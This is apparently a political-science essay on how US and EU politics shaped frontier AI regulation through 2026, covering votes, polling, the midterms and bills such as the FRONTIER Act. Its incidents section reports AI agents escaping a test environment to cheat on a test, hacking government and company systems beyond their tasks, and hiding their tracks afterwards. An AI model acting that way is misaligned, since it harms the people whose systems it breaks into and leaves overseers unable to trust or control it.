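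Votes also differed by nationality within the groups in 2026. Only 7 of the 73 French members who voted supported the omnibus, compared with 65 of 73 who had supported the AI Act. French members made up 11 per cent of those voting but a third of the abstentions. Many of them belonged to the Patriots, but most French members of Renew and the Socialists also abstained (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*). No Swedish member abstained, even though the Sweden Democrats sit with the ECR, where 83 per cent of those voting abstained. The Swedish government had asked for a pause in the AI Act in 2025, which might explain the Swedish members' support. But President Macron had also called for a delay, and most of his party's allies in the Parliament did not vote for one.

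## Security incidents and public attention, 2023 to December 2026

The security hypothesis depends on how serious a threat looks to officials, and the salience hypothesis on how much voters care. In 2026 public attention often did not match the seriousness of the threat. Several of the year's worst incidents stayed out of the news for months, while many American voters were angry about the data centres that companies wanted to build near their homes, an issue with little connection to national security.

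### From forecasts to incidents

In 2023, Sunak and Biden acted mostly on predictions of what future models might do. By 2026, governments could cite test results and real intrusions.

In April AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Stan (2026) explained in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models were trying to cheat on the test. She called the incident the first documented case of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaping a test and attacking another company.

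Agents had already attacked government websites by then, but the public did not know.

| What happened | When | When it became public | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents tried to hack Library and Archives Canada while looking for divorce statistics | May | 1 October | No sign of compromise |
| Agents tried to hack a US Education Department website while looking for school statistics | 17 June | 1 October | No evidence of an effect on services |
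| OpenAI agents got into an Australian government system | June | 24 September | Intrusion succeeded |
| OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's systems | July | July | Intrusion succeeded |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the Australian case (Knox, 2026, *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act*). A week later, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that the agents had started with simple tasks involving public data and later hid what they were doing, though it could not tell whether the cover-up was deliberate (The Straits Times, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*).

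It is less clear who was responsible for the American and Canadian attempts. Transluce, the non-profit laboratory that discovered them, did "not confidently attribute" them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents it had previously linked to the company. The data the agents sought from the Education Department seemed to match a question in a Google test of AI research skills, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). If so, these agents may also have been trying to do well on a test.

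On 1 December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. Zero Energy is better protected than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

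Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives good reasons not to assume that a member of the public could use the model to hack a real company's network. For the test, AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But safeguards would not stop someone who stole the model or found a way around them. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

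These events involve two dangers. AISI's tests measure what a criminal or hostile state could do with a model, which is an argument for testing models before release. The other danger is that agents attack without being told to, as seems to have happened in the Hugging Face and Australian cases. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside OpenAI's own test environment, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Governments that agree the threat is serious could therefore reasonably choose different rules.

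### Warnings from inside the industry

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were failing to "act responsibly". Breese reported that Coxon believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly expressed fears about their companies' products. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing frontier AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described leaders of frontier companies as calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

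David Sacks, the investor who had argued for the moratorium on state AI laws, and others replied that such warnings serve the leading companies. This is a sensible argument, since a large developer can pay for compliance more easily than a start-up can, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. But the argument is stronger against chief executives than against Coxon, who gave up his job.

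It is also hard to reconcile with what Trump wrote that month. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. Mild rules might protect the leading companies and very strict ones might ruin them, but the same rules can't do both.

Not all Republicans agreed with Trump. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the industry's fears overstated, but Senator Thom Tillis objected to the word "hoax" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). They had proposed licences for advanced models three years earlier, so the incidents strengthened a case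 they were already making.

In September 2026, then, some Republicans in Congress believed in the threat, as the security hypothesis requires, but the president apparently did not.

### Support for regulation

Most Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry well before these incidents. A YouGov poll in September 2024 put the share at 72 per cent, up 15 points from a similar poll a year earlier, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

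The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, starting the day Albanese revealed the Australian intrusion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans.

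The table compares the parties' voters on four questions. The second question comes from a 2025 poll that Public Citizen also cites, and the third from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2024 | Wants more regulation of the AI industry | 83% (Harris supporters) | 66% (Trump supporters) | 17 points |
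| 2025 | Government should keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Opposes new data centres in own area | 57% | 38% | 19 points |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The polls used different questions, so they are not evidence that the gap grew over time. The gap is smallest on safety rules, the closest of the four subjects to frontier regulation. In every row except data centres, most voters in both parties were on the same side. If these voters cared enough to vote on the issue, the median voter theorem would predict that both parties move towards stricter rules.

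Advocacy groups have asked more directly about frontier models, but their results need to be read with the wording of the questions in mind. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported a "formal review process" before companies could widely release the most advanced models, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), polled 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). ARI told them that Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced systems for national security risks before release, and about three-quarters said they supported it. Some of that support may have been for Trump rather than for the testing.

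Company reputations are a better measure of how the parties' voters have changed, because the same survey has measured them repeatedly. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026. Republicans also rated Nvidia and Meta more favourably than Democrats did. Anthropic, new to the survey in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026). A few months earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Voters may have been reacting partly to how close each company seemed to Trump, and those who prefer OpenAI do not necessarily oppose regulating it.

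Neither party had won voters' confidence on AI. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. According to the Miami Herald (2026), the political scientist Matt Levendusky saw "real potential rewards to either party" if it could convince the public that it had the right approach.

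Polls in Britain and the EU also found broad support for rules. In surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the share of Britons who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 per cent in 2022–23 to 72 per cent in late 2024 (about 3,500 respondents). In a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people across the EU in spring 2024, 84 per cent agreed that AI needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency at work. Neither question mentioned testing frontier models or measured how much people cared about the issue compared with others.

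### How much voters cared

People can support a rule without considering it when they vote. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues that November, while 93 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. The figure for AI or data centres was similar among Democratic staff (7 per cent) and Republican staff (5 per cent).

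A month later, 40 per cent of registered voters in a Fox News poll called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The two results are compatible because a voter can call many problems urgent but has only one vote for Congress to express a view on all of them.

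The polling company TrueDot showed how much the wording matters in a survey of 1,952 registered voters just before the November elections, described by Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*. Three questions about data centres produced three very different answers:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which issue is most important to your vote? | 3% chose data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | 57% said "a lot" or "some" |
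| Did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote at all? (Those who said yes were then asked how much.) | 33% of everyone asked said they had an influence |

TrueDot asked a randomly chosen half of the sample the second question and the other half the third, so the 24-point difference should come almost entirely from the wording. Many people will say an issue had some influence if the question assumes that it did. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in data centres looking unimportant, but other pollsters also found that AI ranked low. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Cygnal's respondents still put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

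### What the November elections were about

The best evidence that AI did matter comes from the exit polls. In NBC's poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited exit polls as showing that data centres were a top issue for a majority. But voters in NBC's poll could name as many factors as they liked, and more chose government corruption (90 per cent), the cost of living (89 per cent) and the war in Iran (74 per cent). Only 23 per cent called AI and data centres crucial, and about a quarter of voters in the AP Voter Poll said the same of AI data centres. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) said that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

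Voters' views were much clearer in ballot measures specifically about data centres. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. These places were not typical of the country, since many had a particular project to fight, but exit polls found similar views nationally. Seventy-six per cent of voters told CBS they opposed a data centre in their community, including 87 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans.

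CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) shows that most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted for Republican candidates.

Some candidates who campaigned against data centres won their races. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to halt approvals for new ones, defeated Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Democrats were winning across the country, so we cannot tell how many votes this issue added.

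Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) noted that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favourable to AI. This could easily be chance. NOTUS found that nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans it could classify were positive about AI. If losing had nothing to do with AI, we would expect 10 or 11 of the 15 to be AI supporters, and 13 or more would occur about one time in eight. This is only a rough check because the two organisations used different scales.

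Anger about data centres is also distinct from demand for tests on frontier models. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills, while 15 per cent chose harm from AI. A government could respond to the first group by making companies pay for new power lines, without placing any requirements on model developers. Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress also suggest the issues are separate. On a scale from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (favourable), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on AI safety and regulation.

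### Why broad support can change so little

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make developers test their models, and cares only about votes. A simple estimate of what it would gain is

net gain = (support × supporters who would switch) − (opposition × opponents who would switch).

The first term is the share of voters who would move to the governing party because of the rule, and the second is the share who would leave it. If 70 per cent support the rule, 20 per cent oppose it and 3 per cent of each group would switch, the gain is 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5 percentage points. If opponents care more, and 10 per cent of them would switch, the gain falls to 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 points, even though the rule is just as popular.

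These numbers are invented, and 1.5 points could decide a close election. But even the first case is probably optimistic, because voters have no reason to switch if the other party promises the same rule. A government must also weigh the risk of opposing companies that care a great deal about the rule. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025, and its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. When voters support a rule but give it little attention, the companies have an advantage, a situation Culpepper described as quiet politics.

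### When threat and attention rose together

In spring 2026 the threat grew faster than voters' attention to it. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in April, when few congressional staff expected AI to matter to voters. Agents tried to hack the Canadian and American websites in May and June, but Transluce did not tell the Education Department until 25 September. The US government imposed its export controls on Anthropic in June, before any of the four incidents in the table became public, so the controls are better evidence for the security hypothesis than for the salience hypothesis.

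Attention to data centres was rising for other reasons. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans already opposed a data centre in their area by May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Rising electricity bills were a more likely cause than anything officials had learned about hacking.

Security incidents and public attention rose together in September, as Coxon and others issued their warnings and the attack on Australia became public. A government that tightened its rules that autumn could have been responding to the danger, to voters or to both. AI still had to compete with other issues for voters' attention. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in late October.

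AISI published its Zero Energy result four weeks after the American elections, and Britain does not have to hold a general election until 2029. With no national election near in either country, a rule adopted in response to the result would be easier to attribute to the threat than one adopted in September or October.

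## 2026 in the United States: both parties divided over frontier rules

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier developers, which left the US at level 1 of the stringency scale. Members had proposed rules as strict as level 4, and most of the main bills had sponsors from both parties. Republicans disagreed with one another about whether to regulate at all, while Democrats disagreed about how far to go and what to give up in return. President Trump opposed new legislation, although in June his administration used export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

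### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, supported it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

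Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft ran to 269 pages, much of it on other subjects, such as teaching schoolchildren about AI. Frontier developers would have had to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and open their work to independent auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal centre that tests models. Those audits would have put the US at level 3. CAISI would have received $100 million a year and become more like a regulator. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from applying laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

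Bullock thought this was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he opposed it as written. Nobody could say how many state laws it would preempt, because no earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating". He also found that a company that hired an auditor and handed over its records might face no penalty for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

### Why leading Democrats undercut the draft

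A group of House Democrats refused to support the draft on the day of its release because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey led the group, which was preparing AI policies for a future Democratic majority.

The most common objection was to preemption. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed it, and so did the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The frontier laws at risk came from California, New York and Illinois, all states where Democrats govern. Illinois had gone further than the other two by requiring independent audits. By voting for preemption, Democrats in Congress would have cancelled their own party's laws and relied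 on Trump's Commerce Department to enforce the replacement.

Democrats also had an electoral reason to wait. Lieu said his group would finish its own plan by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". A party that expects to win a majority has little reason to give up state laws in June for a compromise it might improve in January. Lieu, however, said the reason was that a bill needs broad agreement before it can pass, and he stressed that his group did not speak for the party's leaders.

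Republican leaders did not adopt the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill, not to Obernolte. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Some industry groups also opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted.

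### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would place duties on three tiers of developer, with each tier also subject to the duties of those below it. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; tell the government about serious safety incidents |
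| Large | Also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

The bill that three Republicans were sponsoring used the computing threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order, which their party had repealed. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

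The verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

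0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so on a simple reading the model would pass. The company would keep part of the benefits, while other people would bear most of the risk.

Companies would choose and pay their verifiers, who might compete to be lenient. To discourage this, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had assessed turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent.

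The bill reaches level 4 through its emergency powers, which would work as follows:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and can then suspend its development, release or use inside the company for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
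3. A final order, lasting up to 90 days, requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Each renewal requires a new one.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in court. Except on constitutional grounds, it cannot challenge the first order in court until a final one exists.

Section 8 also makes this the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan were therefore proposing to give Trump's administration this power while preventing it from using other powers for the same purpose.

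They had also narrowed preemption. States could no longer impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but they could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. This was close to the exchange Bullock had called reasonable, in which states lose only the kinds of rules that Congress replaces.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take office in January. By September, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was friendlier to Trahan's work and cited it as an example of what his party was doing about AI.

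### Positions after the September alarm

The warnings from inside AI companies in September led more politicians to state a position. The table places the main positions on the stringency scale according to the strongest power each proposal would give the state.

| Who | Party | What they wanted | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Republican | No new law; companies police themselves | 0, then 1 |
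| Mike Johnson, House Speaker | Republican | A summit with the companies, which could regulate themselves | 1 |
| John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, senators | Republican and Democrat | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | 3 |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators | Republican and Democrat | The Energy Department runs a testing programme for advanced AI | 3 |
| Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, House members | Republican and Democrat | The FRONTIER Act | 4 |
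| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, House members | Democrat and Republican | A compulsory "kill switch", and a federal power to order shutdowns | 4 |
| Bernie Sanders, senator, and Greg Casar, House member | Independent allied with the Democrats, and Democrat | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Beyond 4 |

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Sanders and Casar go beyond level 4 because they would ban a whole class of systems in advance, whereas a power to block models requires officials to decide that a particular model is dangerous. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026).

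Trump had called the danger a hoax. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but thought Congress did not yet understand the subject well enough to write rules. He also argued that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without a law. But many of them said they wanted a law because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

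On the same day as Trump's post, Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". He wanted a "light touch", but his bill with Klobuchar would require companies to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). The two senators had not published the new text, so their level in the table is provisional. Ted Cruz, who led the 2025 attempt to stop state AI laws, was helping with the bill.

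Ideology predicts the positions at the two ends of the table fairly well, with a Republican president against new rules and a democratic socialist demanding a ban. It is less useful for the positions in between. Every proposal at level 3 or 4 had a sponsor from each party, and Thune was two levels above Johnson. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, appeared at the same event against uncontrolled AI. Even public ownership did not divide left and right as expected. In June, after Sanders proposed that the government take half of the leading AI companies, Trump said he would meet companies to discuss giving the public a stake.

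The table exaggerates Republican support for strict rules. One co-sponsor doesn't commit the rest of the party, and only three House Republicans backed the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call reported that AI regulation barely came up at Republican senators' policy lunch that week. Senator Thom Tillis accepted that the danger was real but wanted the industry to write its own rules first, some of which Congress could later make binding.

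The scale also doesn't capture what divided Democrats most in June, because it measures how strict a federal rule is but not the state rules it would replace. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted independent testing and opposed letting a weak federal standard preempt state rules. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee with the power to demand evidence, Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews, and Jeffries wanted to slow development. Basu concluded that Democrats agreed on the urgency but not on what to do.

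The summit Johnson wanted took place on 29 September. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump had dined with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, two days earlier, and that on the day of the summit he hosted a lunch for a group including Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. He told them that AI leaders "have to self-police". *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) notes that the unpublished agreement left questions about enforcement. A voluntary pact is level 1, so the US stayed at the same level.

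### What the administration did in the name of security

Trump's administration opposed a law but still tested models. CAISI continued its voluntary work with developers, and Trump signed an executive order for wider reviews a few days before the June draft appeared. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, would lead voluntary tests of how well new models could carry out cyberattacks. Bullock saw this as a response to Mythos, after months in which officials had dismissed national security risks from AI. Some senior officials had considered compulsory licences, similar to the approval that new medicines need.

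Officials met the companies on 4 August to review the testing procedure. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials did not plan to publish it and that companies could decline to take part. TechCentral.ie (2026) added that the procedure would cover only "closed" models, which developers keep on their own computers. That limit is odd if security was the only concern, because a company can switch off a closed model after finding a danger but cannot recall an open one that people have already downloaded. The limit may have reflected what the US government could enforce, since many of the strongest open models come from China.

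The sharpest dispute came between those two steps, when at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received the export order that led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before release, but this voluntary testing did not protect it from the order.

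Policy towards China was less consistent. Trump had allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries to ten approved Chinese buyers were still stalled when he met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. The two leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to Creative Collaboration's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* (2026). In September, The Next Web reported, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" by using those models' answers to train their own. The same month, according to Axios, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue with Beijing and a channel for discussing incidents. After meeting Xi again in November, Trump said both wanted "joint guardrails", but he did not describe them.

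Trump was willing to discuss global AI rules as long as the US led. Five days after the order to Anthropic, he and several AI executives discussed American-led global standards at the G7 summit in France, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported that by the White House lunch in September, he was saying that the US "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

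### Regulation by other means

Bullock called the June order a "de facto licensing regime". The order was at least as severe for Anthropic as most regulation, but it differed from the statutory power that Obernolte and Trahan proposed six weeks later.

| | Export order to Anthropic | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter | A stated basis at first, then a written finding |
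| Whom it stops | Foreign nationals, though Anthropic had to shut out everyone | Any users the secretary chooses, and the developer itself |
| How long it lasts | Until officials lifted it, after 18 days | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| How to challenge it | No due process, in Bullock's view | A hearing, then a federal court |

"Licensing" slightly overstates what happened. Under a licence, every company knows that it needs permission and can find out how to get it. Here, officials acted against one company on one occasion, and its competitors learned only that the same could happen to them. That may still have influenced their behaviour, since a developer deciding in August whether to join the voluntary reviews had good reason to consider what officials might do if it refused.

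Free-market conservatives ought to dislike this more than a clear law, because companies cannot plan around a power that officials use without published criteria. Trump's position makes more sense as a defence of presidential authority. He boasted of the power he already had over the companies and objected to Congress adding rules, some of which would have limited his own power. In party research, that defence belongs more to the second dimension than to the economic one.

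Anthropic wanted something closer to the FRONTIER Act. In its statement protesting the order, it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. So in June, one of the most heavily regulated companies was in effect asking for a statute that the president did not want.

### Election money as a rival explanation

Perhaps politicians' positions on AI depended less on party or security than on who funded their campaigns. Elon Musk and political groups that favour the AI industry spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 elections, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. The figure may refer to Musk alone, and he has many political interests besides AI.

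Leading the Future, the $100 million industry network, first targeted Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The AI company Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safety rules. Its early advertisements supported two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts.

Fear of such spending could explain why some Democrats avoided sounding hostile to AI. It explains Trump's position less well, because by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company were all calling for a slower pace, and he dismissed their warnings. If money influenced him, it came from investors such as those around David Sacks, who wanted faster development. Donors also usually choose politicians who already agree with them, so a link between donations and positions does not show which came first.

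The results in November gave legislators less reason to fear the industry's campaign spending. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered, while groups favouring safety rules did well. One Senate race in a year when Republicans were losing across the country is weak evidence about the effect of spending. But if fear of that spending held Democrats back, they should be noticeably bolder in 2027.

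### What Democrats can do with Congress

Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans and winning a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Within days, newly elected Democrats were preparing a series of AI bills, according to Wilkins (2026) in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*.

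Committee chairs can demand documents and call company executives to give evidence without Trump's agreement. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need new forests for all their subpoenas. Lieu had already suggested a special House committee on AI if Democrats won, and his plan for Jeffries was due by the end of the year. Gallego's proposal would create a similar committee in the Senate. These investigations could reveal a good deal about the companies and about how officials chose to act against Anthropic, but they would not move the US up the scale.

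A law is harder. The table assumes that all members vote and that every Democrat and allied independent votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats and allies | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

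Winning four Republican senators looks achievable, since Hawley has his own bill and Thune is working on another. Winning eleven would require a quarter of the party's senators to vote against their own president. In the House, a bill would need about one Republican in six, while the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors. Each Democrat who votes no means one more Republican is needed, and a bill with broad preemption could lose quite a few Democrats.

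Hashim thought that in early 2027 Congress would pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and that Trump might sign it. In his view, Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who told him to back the industry, and companies preparing for a possible Democratic president in 2029 will resist rules less. In September, Basu had called federal agreement that year "almost unimaginable" and thought it unlikely before early 2029, whoever won Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a veto to push Democrats towards lighter rules.

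Londono's prediction seems the most plausible of the three, because Democrats have something to trade. Trump has wanted a single national standard since 2025, and only Congress can give him a secure one. A bill that combined tests for frontier developers with limited preemption would let him claim a success, though it would also revive the argument that split Democrats in June. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Neither route had produced a law by early December, and the forecast that Trump will sign one rests mostly on guesses about his mood.

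### How far the threat moved Republicans

The security hypothesis is that politicians change course because of a threat, so those who already wanted rules provide little evidence for or against it. Hawley is one of them, as is Thune, who had worked on AI bills for years. Houchin had backed the June draft before OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July. She then used the incident to argue for the FRONTIER Act, saying that such events "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

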